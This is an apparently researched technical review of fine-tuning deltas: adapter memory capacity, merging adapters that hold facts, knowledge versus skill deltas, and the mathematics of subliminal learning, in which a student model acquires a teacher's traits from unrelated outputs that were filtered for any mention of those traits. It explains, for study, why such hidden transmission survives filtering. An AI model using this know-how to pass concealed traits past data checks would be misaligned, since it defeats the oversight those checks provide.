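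Storing random text seems to require nothing from pre-training except a suitable output scale. Tan and colleagues attached a rank-16 adapter to a frozen copy of the small model with random weights, and it stored only 0.71 bits per trainable weight. The random model's outputs were so flat that no token could get a probability above about 2%. When they also trained a single number that multiplied all the logits, the figure rose to 3.23, compared with 2.96 for the pre-trained model with the same addition. A liking for owls, by contrast, draws on what the base model has already learned.

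### Why adapters seem to fill up early

These two sets of results seem to conflict. A PhoneBook entry takes 20 to 30 tokens, so 20,000 tokens hold at most about 1,000 phone numbers, or 33,000 bits. Even a rank-2 adapter on all layers of Llama 3.1 8B has more than 5 million trainable weights. At 2 bits per weight, it should be able to store over 10 million bits, 300 times what the largest of these phone books needs.

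The adapters therefore can't have been full in Tan and colleagues' sense. More likely, training stopped too soon. Back and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps of eight examples each. If every example is one entry, the model saw each of 1,000 entries about twelve times. They also set the LoRA constant α equal to the rank, which tends to make higher-rank adapters change faster at the same learning rate. Some of the apparent gain in capacity from higher rank may therefore come from faster learning.

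The same doubt applies to their test with a phone book of 64,000 tokens. One rank-32 adapter trained on the whole book performed poorly, while eight rank-4 adapters, each trained on an eighth of it, did well when the experimenters always activated the correct one. The total number of trainable weights was the same. But if each small adapter was also trained for 1,500 steps, as the listed settings imply, it was trained on each of its entries eight times as often as the large adapter was.

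Another experiment by Tan and colleagues shows how much memorisation depends on repetition. They hid 36 random eight-digit identifiers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, in the training data for an ordinary question-answering task. The adapter had 2.2 million trainable weights, which gave it ample capacity to store them. After three passes through the data, it had memorised on average 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared sixteen times.

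If the adapter has memorised exactly 18.9 bits of an identifier, it has 72% of the information, but the 7.5 missing bits mean that the model gives the full correct answer a probability of only 1 in 2^7.5, or about half a percent. Even with 23.8 bits, the probability is only about 16%. A lossy copy of a fact is therefore very different from a lossy copy of a disposition. A student with 72% of a liking for owls would plausibly still name owls more often than before, whereas one with 72% of the bits of an identifier would almost always get it wrong, and what it had learned would be visible only in its probabilities.

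### What happens when fact-holding deltas are merged

Averaging is likely to be hard on facts, because it nearly removes changes peculiar to one model, as in the merges by Hitit and colleagues. A phone number that only one model has learned is such a change. Suppose each of N deltas is the sum of a shared part s, such as the habit of giving short factual answers, and a private part uᵢ that holds the facts only that model has learned. Then

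sum of the deltas = N × s + (u₁ + … + u_N)

average of the deltas = s + (u₁ + … + u_N)/N

No single scaling factor is right for both facts and shared habits when merging N deltas. Adding the deltas keeps each fact at full strength but makes the shared habits N times too strong, while averaging them gets the habits right but shrinks every fact to 1/N of its strength.

The results of Back and colleagues are consistent with this. For these tests they used documents instead of phone numbers, training each of 15 adapters on the introduction to a different machine-learning paper. They wrote 30 questions per paper, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 10. For each question they merged the three adapters whose papers looked most relevant. Scores collapsed when they simply added the three deltas, and taking the exact average of the deltas recovered most of the loss. TIES, which uses trimming and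 a sign vote, did slightly better and came close to a single adapter trained on all 15 papers. DARE, which deletes random entries and enlarges the rest, did worse, as might be expected if any entry can matter to some fact.

The software sometimes chose the wrong papers, so that experiment mixes two sources of error. In the next one, Back and colleagues always included the right adapters and varied how many they merged, from one to five. The score, which they show only as a graph, fell with each adapter they added.

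They do give figures for two sets of questions about long texts, QuALITY and NarrativeQA. For both, they cut each text into pieces and trained a rank-4 adapter on each piece. QuALITY is multiple-choice and scored by accuracy, while NarrativeQA asks about stories and is scored by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer.

| Closed-book setting | QuALITY, Llama 3.1 8B | QuALITY, Qwen3 8B | NarrativeQA, Llama 3.1 8B | NarrativeQA, Qwen3 8B |
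|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.0 | 26.1 | 13.1 | 16.4 |
| One chosen adapter | 37.8 | 39.5 | 20.0 | 19.1 |
| Three chosen adapters, merged | 42.4 | 46.3 | 22.4 | 21.2 |
| One adapter for the whole text | 42.4 | 44.1 | 27.1 | 25.8 |

Merging three adapters beat picking one in every comparison, so the facts in them can't have cancelled out. Merging has an advantage because the adapter picked is sometimes for the wrong piece of text, and some answers draw on several pieces. On NarrativeQA, where answers often depend on parts of a story that are far apart, the merged adapter still did much worse than a single adapter trained on the whole text.

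Quek and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how much accuracy merging loses. Their system trains a "memory model" on questions and answers generated from a collection of documents. A second model, the executive, answers users by sending simpler questions to the memory model. To test merging, they divided the NarrativeQA material into two non-overlapping halves, with about 640,000 generated question-and-answer pairs each. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each half and merged the two copies in 14 ways. The best merge had the following accuracy with each of two executives.

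| Source of facts | Qwen2.5-32B as executive | Gemini 3 Flash as executive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 26.6% |
| Two memory models, merged | 15.8% | 34.5% |
| One memory model trained on both halves | 26.9% | 53.6% |

With Qwen as the executive, the merged memory adds 10.5 points to what the executive manages alone, while joint training adds 21.5. So the merge keeps about half of the benefit. With Gemini it keeps only 29%. These figures are probably a little generous, because Quek and colleagues chose the best merge using the same questions on which they report it. Simply adding the two deltas gave 12.7% with Qwen, and the worst method gave 7.9%. (The paper says that the merged memory still beats every document-search system it tested. This is true with Gemini, but with Qwen two of those systems scored above 20%.)

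The paper does not report each half-model's accuracy on its own half before merging, which would be the natural baseline. Joint training is a reasonable substitute because it shows that one model of this size can learn both halves. The drop in accuracy after merging therefore can't come from a lack of capacity.

Similar inputs may be part of the reason. Weight disentanglement requires that each delta not change the model's outputs on the other tasks' inputs. That is easier when one task is recognising cars and the other is classifying satellite images. Two phone books contain different names, but the questions used to look up numbers in them are almost identical, so a delta trained on one book could easily change the digits the model produces for names in the other.

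Small disturbances also add up over a long answer. If a merged model gets each digit of a phone number right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it gets all ten right only 60% of the time. At 80% per digit, it gets all ten right 11% of the time. Merging adapters that hold phone numbers would probably reduce accuracy more than the document experiments suggest, because many questions about a story have one- or two-word answers that the rest of the plot makes easier to guess.

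### Are facts and skills separate parts of a delta?

If facts and skills occupied separate parts of a delta, it might be possible to transfer either without the other. They do differ in how much memory they need. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 2,000 three-digit additions, which raised its accuracy on new sums from 77% to about 95%. They compared its predictions on the training sums with those on new sums, then subtracted the difference they found for an adapter trained on other sums. By this measure, the adapter had stored only about 193 bits specific to its training examples, enough for six phone numbers. The improvement in arithmetic therefore hardly depended on remembering particular sums.

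*Knowledge is Not Enough* makes the stronger argument that facts and skills lie in different directions in weight space. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on documents gives a "knowledge" delta. The fine-tuned model is then trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions about those documents without seeing the text, and the weight change during this second stage is the "skill" delta. The cosine of the angle between two deltas is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

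| Pair of deltas | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and skill, same documents | −0.002 |
| Knowledge and skill, different documents | −0.001 |
| Knowledge and knowledge, different documents | 0.031 |
| Skill and skill, different documents | 0.026 |

The first result also held on two other benchmarks, one of which used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm. The last two rows are an important control because two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal. These rows show that deltas of the same kind have a little in common, while deltas of different kinds don't.

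But 0.031 is also close to zero, equivalent to an angle of 88 degrees, compared with 90 for knowledge and skill. By this measure, two sets of facts are nearly as separate from each other as facts are from skills, yet the merged memory models lost half or more of their benefit. Orthogonal deltas can still interfere, as they did in the previous section's toy network.

*Knowledge is Not Enough* offers a proof that orthogonality keeps the two apart inside the model. Take a layer with input x, and let A and B be the two deltas for its weight matrix, so that they contribute xA and xB to the output. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, with variance σ², the average overlap of the two contributions is

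E[(xA)·(xB)] = σ² × (the sum of the products of matching entries of A and B)

and the sum on the right is zero when the deltas are orthogonal. A second step argues that in high dimensions the overlap stays close to this average for nearly every individual input, provided the input's components are independent of one another. But both steps cover only one layer at a time, and both idealise its inputs. The inputs to a real layer don't vary equally in all directions, nor are their components independent, and later layers can combine contributions that were separate when they arrived.

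Every comparison also has a confound, because the facts came from supervised training and the skills from reinforcement learning. The right angle between their deltas might therefore reflect the training method rather than the content. Teaching a skill by supervised training and comparing its delta with that of facts taught the same way would help settle this. The opposite test, teaching arbitrary facts by reinforcement learning, is barely possible. When Tan and colleagues tried it with their hidden identifiers, the model never happened to produce a correct one, so it never received a reward for one and learned nothing about them.

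The practical results are more persuasive than the geometry. *Knowledge is Not Enough* takes the skill delta learned on one set of documents and adds it at full strength to models fine-tuned on other documents. This raised accuracy from 39.7% to 56.9% on a version of the SQuAD reading test in which the model must answer without seeing the passage, and from 30.1% to 38.1% on questions about much longer documents. When models had to use software tools from memory, the success rate rose from 21.9% to 32.2%. It rose in all 20 categories, although the skill delta came only from film tools.

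The skill delta contained nothing about the new passages, so it must have helped the models use information they already had. A model can easily store a fact in a form that a later question fails to bring out, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that a delta lacks the fact. Back and colleagues found the same with their machine-learning papers. A Llama adapter trained on the raw text scored 3.2 out of 10, while one trained on 40 questions and answers made from that text scored 5.9.

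The order of operations also mattered. On ten of the long documents, fine-tuning alone gave 32.9%. Adding the skill delta afterwards gave 44.6%, close to the 46.2% from 100 steps of reinforcement learning on each document. Adding the delta before fine-tuning gave 36.5%, and fine-tuning the model trained with reinforcement learning directly on the new documents gave 30.3%. Here, adding the delta last preserved the facts and the skill better than fine-tuning a model that already had the skill.

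So adding a skill seems to damage a set of stored facts much less than adding more facts does. The comparison is inexact because the merging experiments used different models and questions. A higher average also doesn't show that every fact was retained. Some of the gain on SQuAD may come from better use of the base model's existing knowledge, since it could answer 32.7% of the questions before it saw any of the passages.

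## Why would training on unrelated outputs pull a student towards its teacher's weights?

There is a mathematical reason for a student in a subliminal-learning experiment to move towards its teacher's weights if the two models share a base, even though the student receives only the teacher's outputs. Every output of a network depends on many of the same weights, so fine-tuning a model to prefer owls also slightly changes how it continues a list of numbers. When the student learns to reproduce those changes, gradient descent tends to move its weights in a direction similar to the one the teacher's weights moved in during fine-tuning.

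### A single training step

Let θ₀ be the base weights, Δ the teacher's delta, and f(x; θ) the outputs of a network with weights θ on an unrelated prompt x. If the delta is small, the outputs change almost in proportion to it:

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) − f(x; θ₀) ≈ JΔ

J is a matrix of gradients, with one row for each output and one column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that weight changes. The student starts at θ₀, so JΔ is also the gap between the teacher's outputs and the student's.

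Now train the student to close that gap, with half the squared error as the penalty. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the penalty fastest, which is Jᵀ times the gap. With step size η, and adding up over all the unrelated prompts, the student's first step is

step = η × GΔ, where G = sum of JᵀJ

J turns the teacher's delta into a change in outputs, and Jᵀ turns that change back into a change in weights. To find out whether the step goes towards the teacher, take its inner product with the delta:

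Δ · (ηGΔ) = η × sum of ‖JΔ‖²

This is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if the delta leaves all the unrelated outputs unchanged to first order. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) and *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) both derive this expression for the first step. The derivation doesn't involve the trait, so filtering the data for mentions of owls doesn't affect the argument.

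But a non-negative inner product is a weak condition, because the step can still be almost at right angles to Δ. The step points along GΔ, and G magnifies the parts of the delta that strongly affect the unrelated outputs and shrinks the rest.

The linear approximation also gets less accurate as the delta grows. In Madl's experiments on small image networks, the cosine between the student's actual first step and the predicted GΔ fell from 0.98 to 0.87 as the teacher moved further from the base.

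The result also assumes plain gradient descent on all the weights. Adam, the optimiser in most of these experiments, rescales the step separately for each weight, and its first step keeps only the sign of each gradient. For a single output with J = (3, 1) and a delta of (1, −2), the plain step is proportional to (3, 1), whose inner product with the delta is 1. Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1), whose inner product with the delta is −1, so the student moves away from the teacher.

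LoRA causes a similar problem, because at first the student can move only in directions that its randomly initialised matrix A allows. The alignment is still non-negative on average over random choices of A, but not necessarily for a particular choice. The optimiser may matter little in practice, since Madl's results on image networks also held under plain stochastic gradient descent.

### What changes when the student sees only sampled tokens

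Language models are trained to match tokens or probabilities rather than to minimise squared error. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) work out what difference this makes in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*.

At one position in the text, let p be the teacher's list of token probabilities and q the student's. In logit distillation, the first step is η × Jᵀ(p − q). Sampled-token training replaces p with e, a list with a 1 for the token the teacher drew and 0 for every other token, so the step is η × Jᵀ(e − q). The average of e is p, so the two steps are the same on average, as are the two penalties.

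Near the base, p − q is approximately ΛJΔ, where Λ = diag(q) − qqᵀ describes how the softmax turns small changes in logits into changes in probability. The average step is therefore

η × FΔ, where F = average of JᵀΛJ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the model's probabilities. It replaces G, and the inner product of FΔ with Δ can't be negative either.

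Individual samples give a much noisier signal than the teacher's full probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives some token a probability of 40% and the base gives it 39%. The signal is the difference of 0.01, but a single draw replaces 0.40 with either 1 or 0, which has a standard deviation of about 0.49. Averaging would take about 2,400 draws to reduce the error to the size of the signal. Chen and colleagues show that with N independent tokens, the noise in the average step has covariance of about F/N.

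They derived this for a student that learns a single steering vector. The same algebra applies to weights, since it doesn't depend on what kind of parameter is trained, but they did not test LoRA or full fine-tuning.

In these experiments, the teacher was Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B with a known vector added to its activations, and the student had to learn that vector from lists of numbers. The first training steps pointed in almost the same direction whether they were computed from sampled tokens or from full probabilities. With further training, the learned vectors became very different, because later steps have to recover directions that barely affect the outputs. Those steps amplify the weak signal in these directions, but they also amplify the sampling noise.

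With 500 number sequences, the student trained on sampled tokens was closest to the teacher's vector after 100 updates. By update 1,000, its relative squared error had risen to 2.76, where an untrained student scores 1. With 8,000 sequences, the error kept falling until update 880. Drawing more replies to the same 500 prompts worked as well as writing new prompts, so the small datasets were limited more by the number of replies than by the variety of prompts.

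### What full training recovers

Suppose that the student matches the teacher's exact outputs, without sampling noise, and trains for as long as it likes. Its steps add up in a simple way if the linear approximation holds throughout. Split the delta into components along the eigenvectors of G, which are the directions that G only stretches. After k steps, the student has recovered this fraction of the component with stretching factor λ:

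1 − (1 − ηλ)^k

With a suitable step size, the fraction approaches 1 for every λ above zero, quickly if λ is large and slowly if it is small. If λ is zero, the fraction stays at zero. Moving the weights in such a direction doesn't change the unrelated outputs, so the outputs contain no information about how far the teacher moved that way. Full training therefore recovers only the projection of the delta onto the directions that affect the unrelated outputs.

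A network with three weights shows what this means. Let the teacher's delta be (2, 1, 1), and let the only unrelated output be the sum of the first two weights, so that the one visible direction is (1, 1, 0). The teacher's output has risen by 2 + 1 = 3. The student's first step is proportional to (3, 3, 0), and every later step is also a multiple of (1, 1, 0). Training ends when the student's output has risen by 3 as well, which happens at a shift of (1.5, 1.5, 0). The cosine between this shift and the delta is

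(2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1.5) / (√6 × √4.5) ≈ 0.87

That is a very close match by the usual standards of high-dimensional geometry. But there are three other outputs that were not used in training, and each depends on a single weight.

| Output reads | Teacher's change | Student's change |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | 2 | 1.5 |
| Second weight | 1 | 1.5 |
| Third weight | 1 | 0 |

The student's first output changes by 75% as much as the teacher's, its second by 150%, and its third not at all. The student therefore misses one of the three things the teacher learned, even though it reproduces the unrelated output perfectly and its shift is closely aligned with the delta.

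Under the partial-copy hypothesis, the student's delta is c times the teacher's plus a remainder. Here c is 0.75 and the remainder is (0, 0.75, −0.75). For any exact projection, c is the square of the cosine. The remainder arises because the outputs reflected only part of the teacher's delta, not because of habits of writing numbers, and it accounts for half of the change in the second weight. A merged model with 75% of the delta would have shown 75% of the teacher's change in all three outputs. If the theory is right, a student is more like a merge with a filtered delta than one with a uniformly weakened delta.

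Whether a trait transfers therefore depends on whether the part of the delta behind it is visible. Zhang and Chen estimated this for small networks by computing the projection directly. They trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), then made the teacher by training it further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the same network as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's ten digit outputs, on pictures of digits.

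In a network with four hidden units, the projection kept about 45% of the delta's effect on the swap, and the student confused trousers and sandals at 41% of the teacher's rate. Both figures have a standard error of around 16 points. For two small convolutional networks, which process images in local patches, visibility and transfer were both close to zero. (Simulated quantum networks, the paper's main subject, passed on 95%.)

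The projection kept far more of the delta when the student instead matched six spare outputs on 102,400 images of random noise. It kept 97% of the delta's length and 93% of its effect on digit recognition.

### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues, who reported subliminal learning, also proved a theorem about it. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem for a student and teacher that share a starting point. If the student takes a single gradient step from there on any of the teacher's outputs, that step has a non-negative inner product with the teacher's own update. Madl states that the step either moves the student towards the teacher or is orthogonal to that direction.

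Suppose the teacher's delta is one small gradient step on its training loss, the average penalty over everything it was trained on. The delta then points in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. If the student's small step has a non-negative inner product with the delta, it can't raise the loss, to first order. So a student that trains on lists of numbers should get no worse, and usually slightly better, at whatever its teacher was trained to do.

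But the theorem covers only the total training loss, not the loss on each item. Suppose a teacher with two weights learns two facts. The loss on fact A falls fastest along (3, 0), and the loss on fact B falls fastest along (−1, 2). The teacher's step is their sum, (2, 2). To first order, the fall in each loss is the inner product of the step with that loss's direction, so the loss on A falls by 6 and the loss on B falls by 2, in arbitrary units. If the unrelated outputs reveal only the first weight, the student moves along (2, 0). The loss on A then falls by 6, but the loss on B rises by 2. The total still falls by 4, as the theorem requires, even though the student is worse at fact B than the base model was.

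This may matter little for a broad disposition, because thousands of training examples pull the weights in similar directions and the result depends on their average. With a phone book, however, the average penalty can fall while the student gets worse on many of the numbers.

The theorem also covers just one small step. Zhang and Chen read it as a local statement, since each later step starts from different weights, with a different J. They trained teachers on digits at increasing learning rates. Student accuracy at first rose with the teacher's, then fell once the teacher's delta became too large.

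Transfer also failed when Brockers and colleagues made the last hidden layer very wide. The teacher still learned to recognise digits, but the student's accuracy collapsed even though both models had started with identical weights. The main cause was that the student's output weights drifted during training, so they no longer mapped its hidden layer to outputs as the teacher's did. The theorem also doesn't cover models with different starting weights, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer between such models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*.

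### Tests on handwritten digits

Cloud and colleagues also ran a much simpler experiment than the one with owls, and most tests of the theory use it. A small network has ten outputs for the ten digits, plus a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher is trained to classify MNIST digits using only the ten digit outputs. Its auxiliary outputs change too, because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and is trained to match only the teacher's auxiliary outputs, on images of random noise. The experimenters then test whether the student can classify digits, although it was never trained on digit images or labels. In this experiment, the shared base is a randomly initialized network, and the trait is the ability to classify digits.

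Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran this with three auxiliary outputs, 60,000 noise images and 100 random seeds. The students classified 55.3% of digits correctly on average, where guessing would give 10%. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 76% across seeds.

At every step, they compared the gradient the student was following with the gradient that would have improved its digit classification. The inner product was positive on 78% of steps, but the mean cosine was only 0.0075. The network has about 270,000 weights, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of around ±0.002. The alignment is very slight, though a few times larger than chance would typically produce on a single step. Even a slight bias accumulates over some 300 steps if it is consistent, while random deviations largely cancel.

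Kitkana and Arora then removed the alignment by subtracting the component of the student's gradient that pointed along the digit gradient whenever the two gradients had a positive inner product. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, which is chance. The students still matched the auxiliary outputs just as well, so the tiny component that had improved their digit accuracy contributed almost nothing to the task they were trained on. A milder intervention, which penalised the student for departing from the base early in training, reduced the alignment but left accuracy at 49.0%.

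The drop from 55% to 10% in the removal test is weaker evidence than it looks. Subtracting every component that improves digit classification will prevent improvement almost by construction, unless effects beyond first order are large. The test shows that they weren't large here.

The removal also left unchanged any steps that made classification worse, so the digit loss rose markedly. The removed component came from the gradient of the digit loss at the student's current weights, not from the teacher's delta. The result supports the first-order account of how the skill is learned, but it doesn't test whether the student was moving along the delta.

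Madl's experiments give more direct evidence on this. Before training any student, Madl computed the cosine between the student's first step and the teacher's delta for each of 54 kinds of noise image. The cosine predicted the students' eventual digit accuracy with a rank correlation of 0.95. Neither the size of the first step nor how closely the student finally matched the auxiliary outputs predicted accuracy. The distance the student moved along the teacher's delta during training tracked accuracy even more closely than the cosine did, with a correlation of 0.98.

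In one test of the method, Madl expected noise made only of fine detail to transfer badly, because digits seemed to be smooth shapes. The fitted curve predicted 81.5% accuracy from this noise's cosine of 0.056, and the students reached 82.5%. They learned most of the skill even though their first step was almost at right angles to the delta. In another test, mixing two kinds of noise to raise the cosine from 0.012 to 0.042 raised accuracy from 12% to 54%.

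Students also picked up what their particular teacher had learned. When Madl trained teachers on scrambled labels, with every picture of one digit labelled as another, the students learned the same scrambled labels. Training on noise therefore gives students more than generally useful hidden features that happen to suit digits.

These results support the partial-copy hypothesis, but they come from tiny networks with random starting weights and short training. In a small transformer, the rank correlation dropped to 0.45.

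The digit experiment also doesn't fit the steering-vector account. A steering vector is the same for every input, like the biases in a simple network. When Blank and colleagues froze the weight matrices and trained only the student's biases, accuracy stayed close to 10%. They conclude that their explanation applies to language models and leave open what explains the digit result.

### How many outputs, and which inputs?

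*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same experiment by tracking how the network's outputs change instead of its weights. It uses a kernel, a matrix that describes how training on one input changes the network's response to another. The network turns an input into hidden features, and two separate sets of output weights, W_digit and W_aux, map those features to outputs. The kernel for the features, K, describes how a weight change that alters the features of a noise image also alters those of a digit image.

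Suppose the teacher takes one step on a single digit image, and the student then takes one step on a single noise image. The effect on the student's ten digit scores is approximately

change in scores = constant × M Mᵀ × (correct label − predicted probabilities), where M = W_digit K W_auxᵀ

The formula reads from right to left. The final bracket is the correction that the teacher's training applied to its digit scores. Multiplying by Mᵀ gives the change in the teacher's auxiliary outputs on the noise image. The student copies that change, and multiplying by M gives the effect on the student's digit scores. Both multiplications use the same matrix M, one of them transposed, because the two models share their starting weights.

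A matrix of the form MMᵀ is positive semi-definite, so the change it produces never has a negative inner product with the correction. This inner product is the earlier sum of squares, written in terms of the outputs. To first order, then, the student's penalty on that digit can't rise.

For one image learned in one step, the formula guarantees that an individual item gets no worse. The guarantee disappears once the teacher learns from many images, because the teacher's corrections for other images also shift the student's scores on this one, in either direction. Li and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that these effects are noise that averages out over training. Their measurements agree with this assumption. Over 1,500 steps, the effect of each student update on the digit scores was noisy but persistently in the right direction.

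They also confirmed that the skill passes through the shared hidden layer. With both sets of output weights frozen, students still reached 73.1%, compared with 75.2% when all the weights could change. With the hidden layer frozen, students stayed at chance.

The number of auxiliary outputs limits how much information passes from teacher to student. If a network has 100 hidden features and three auxiliary outputs, those outputs give only three combinations of the features for each noise image. In the formula, the matrix W_auxᵀW_aux appears in the middle of MMᵀ, and its rank can't exceed the number of auxiliary outputs. Li and colleagues varied that number from 1 to 100. Accuracy rose steeply at first and levelled off between five and ten outputs. The best students reached about 83%, compared with about 96% for the teachers.

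An informal post, *zroe1's shortform*, offers tentative evidence of the same limit inside the weights. In a student network's last hidden layer, the number of principal components (the directions of greatest variation) that stood out above those of the untrained network roughly matched the number of auxiliary outputs. The post presents its ideas as speculative and incomplete.

However, Brockers and colleagues made up for this limit by using many more noise images, reaching about 83% accuracy with a single auxiliary output. The rank limit applies to each image separately. Different images activate different hidden units, so the same output depends on a different combination of weights for each image. In the first derivation, each image contributes at most one direction to G per auxiliary output, but G is a sum over all the images, so more images can make more directions visible.

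Adding auxiliary outputs did not make up for having too few images. With 1,000 noise images per pass through the data, accuracy levelled off at about 29% no matter how many auxiliary outputs the network had.

This also helps to explain why noise makes good training data. Li and colleagues got the highest accuracy with uniform and Gaussian noise. Real MNIST digits did worse, and a constant grey image was among the inputs that did worst or failed. Li and colleagues argue that random pixels excite the hidden layer in every direction, while natural images excite fewer. It follows from the projection picture that the student can learn about a direction only if that direction affects some output.

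The kernel alone doesn't fully explain the result with digits, though, because one picture of a digit should overlap strongly with another. The noise also has to suit the network. In experiments by Brockers and colleagues, convolutional students needed smooth, cloud-like noise because independent random pixels did not reliably activate their features.

Li and colleagues then looked for the same patterns in a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a teacher prompted to love cats. In the standard experiment with numbers, students named a cat as their favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for students of an unprompted teacher.

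To imitate the limit on outputs, they trained more students to match only some of the 3,584 numbers in the teacher's final hidden state. Students trained to match one number chose cats about 6% of the time, compared with 50–63% for two to five numbers and about 88% for 500, close to the teacher's 90%. Transferring a preference for cats evidently takes very little bandwidth. In ordinary training, the model's output layer shouldn't impose this kind of limit, because it has far more tokens than hidden features.

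They also varied the prompts that the teacher answered. Random numbers gave 90.8%, strings of random words 63.1%, and medical questions 34.3%. They predicted this order, but the data differed in more than randomness. The 10,000 medical replies came from only 30 questions, so they also lacked variety, and they consisted of sentences instead of numbers.

The theory is also hard to apply to these students because the proof that the inner product is non-negative requires a teacher delta, and their teacher was prompted, so it had none. Li and colleagues did not look for a weight change that would have changed the outputs in the same way as the prompt.

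## Why does a shared base matter, and is it necessary?

Adding a delta works best on the base it came from, and the first-order argument for subliminal learning assumes that the student starts from its teacher's weights. When Cloud and colleagues paired models with independent starting points, they found no transfer. This shared requirement is the main circumstantial argument for the partial-copy hypothesis, since two processes that fail under the same condition may be the same process. Researchers have since weakened that argument by finding some cases where deltas work on other bases and some where traits pass between models with no common base.

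### Hidden units in a different order

A network with one input x and two hidden units shows why an unrelated base causes problems. Each unit multiplies x by its input weight and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The network then multiplies each unit's output by an output weight and adds the results.

| Network | Unit 1 (input weight, output weight) | Unit 2 (input weight, output weight) | Output |
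|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | x |
| B | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | x |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

In network A, unit 1 handles positive inputs and unit 2 handles negative ones. Network B has the same units in the opposite order, so it computes the same function. Averaging their weights produces a network that outputs zero for every input.

Moving a delta between them fails too. Suppose fine-tuning teaches network A to double positive inputs by raising unit 1's output weight from 1 to 2. The delta is then +1 on that weight and zero elsewhere. In network B, the same weight belongs to the unit for negative inputs, and adding 1 changes it from −1 to 0. Network B still doesn't double positive inputs, and it now outputs zero for all negative ones. If we first swap the delta's entries to match B's order, adding it makes B double positive inputs and leaves its outputs for negative ones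 unchanged.

Crisostomi gives the general rule, known as permutation symmetry, that reordering a layer's units leaves the network's function unchanged as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and the counts for separate layers multiply. Nothing makes two networks trained from different random weights arrive at the same ordering. Fine-tuning from a common base avoids this problem because each hidden unit keeps its role from pre-training, so entries at the same position in two deltas refer to the same unit (Song and Zheng, 2026, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*).

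### Linear mode connectivity

Two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low all along the straight line between their weights. Crisostomi measures departures from this with the loss barrier:

barrier = highest loss on the line − average of the losses at its two ends

In the example above, the network a fraction λ of the way from A to B outputs (1 − 2λ)²x. If the correct output is x and x² averages 1, A and B both have a mean squared error of 0, but the error is about 0.56 a quarter of the way between them and 1 at the midpoint. The barrier is therefore 1.

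Crisostomi recounts experiments in which Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of an image network from the same checkpoint, with the data in different orders. If the copies split off after a short initial stretch of training, the line between them had almost no barrier. Song and Zheng give a bound that helps to explain this. The loss of the average exceeds the mean loss of the two models by at most

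(C/8) × (distance between the two models)²

where C is the greatest curvature of the loss. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way, which keeps the distance small.

Linear mode connectivity concerns a single task, but most merges combine models for different tasks, and a model fine-tuned for one may be poor at the other. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) described a property that fits this case better in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*. For two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂ and any α between 0 and 1, cross-task linearity means that at every layer

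features of (αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) ≈ α × features of θ₁ + (1 − α) × features of θ₂

Averaging the weights then has nearly the same effect as running both models and averaging their internal activations. Zhou and colleagues checked this on networks fine-tuned from a common base to recognise differently rotated digits or different groups of objects. The two methods produced activations with nearly the same direction and length. For networks A and B, the results are very different. When x = 3, their hidden values are (3, 0) and (0, 3), which average to (1.5, 1.5), but the averaged network's hidden values are (0, 0).

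If the relation also holds between a base and a model fine-tuned from it, adding a fraction c of the delta to the base moves its activations about a fraction c of the way to the fine-tuned model's. Behaviours could still fade at different rates, as they did when Huang and colleagues halved the chat vector, because a half-sized change in activations may change the most likely token in one answer but not in another.

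### Carrying a delta to another base

The easiest case is a later version of the same model. Lin and colleagues experimented with five checkpoints of OLMo 2, all from one training run, so reordered units are an unlikely explanation for the failures. Distance in weight space must matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the distance between two checkpoints is the same in both directions and a delta can still help in only one. The third checkpoint's delta raised the fifth checkpoint's arithmetic score from 65.5% to 70.3%, while the fifth checkpoint's delta slightly lowered the third's score, from 24.4% to 24.0%. Lin and colleagues suggest that a more capable model makes better use of another model's delta.

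Grafting a delta onto another checkpoint can improve its score but still fall well short of fine-tuning it directly. Adding the second checkpoint's delta to the third raised the third's score to 39.8%, whereas direct fine-tuning raised it to 60.4%.

With finished models, the loss can be much smaller. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish and added the delta to Llama 3.1 Instruct. The newer model's score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2%, the same as the fine-tuned older model's. A Sinhala delta lowered the newer model's score from 33.0% to 32.3%, but the newer model already scored higher than the older one fine-tuned on Sinhala, so there was little to gain from the delta.

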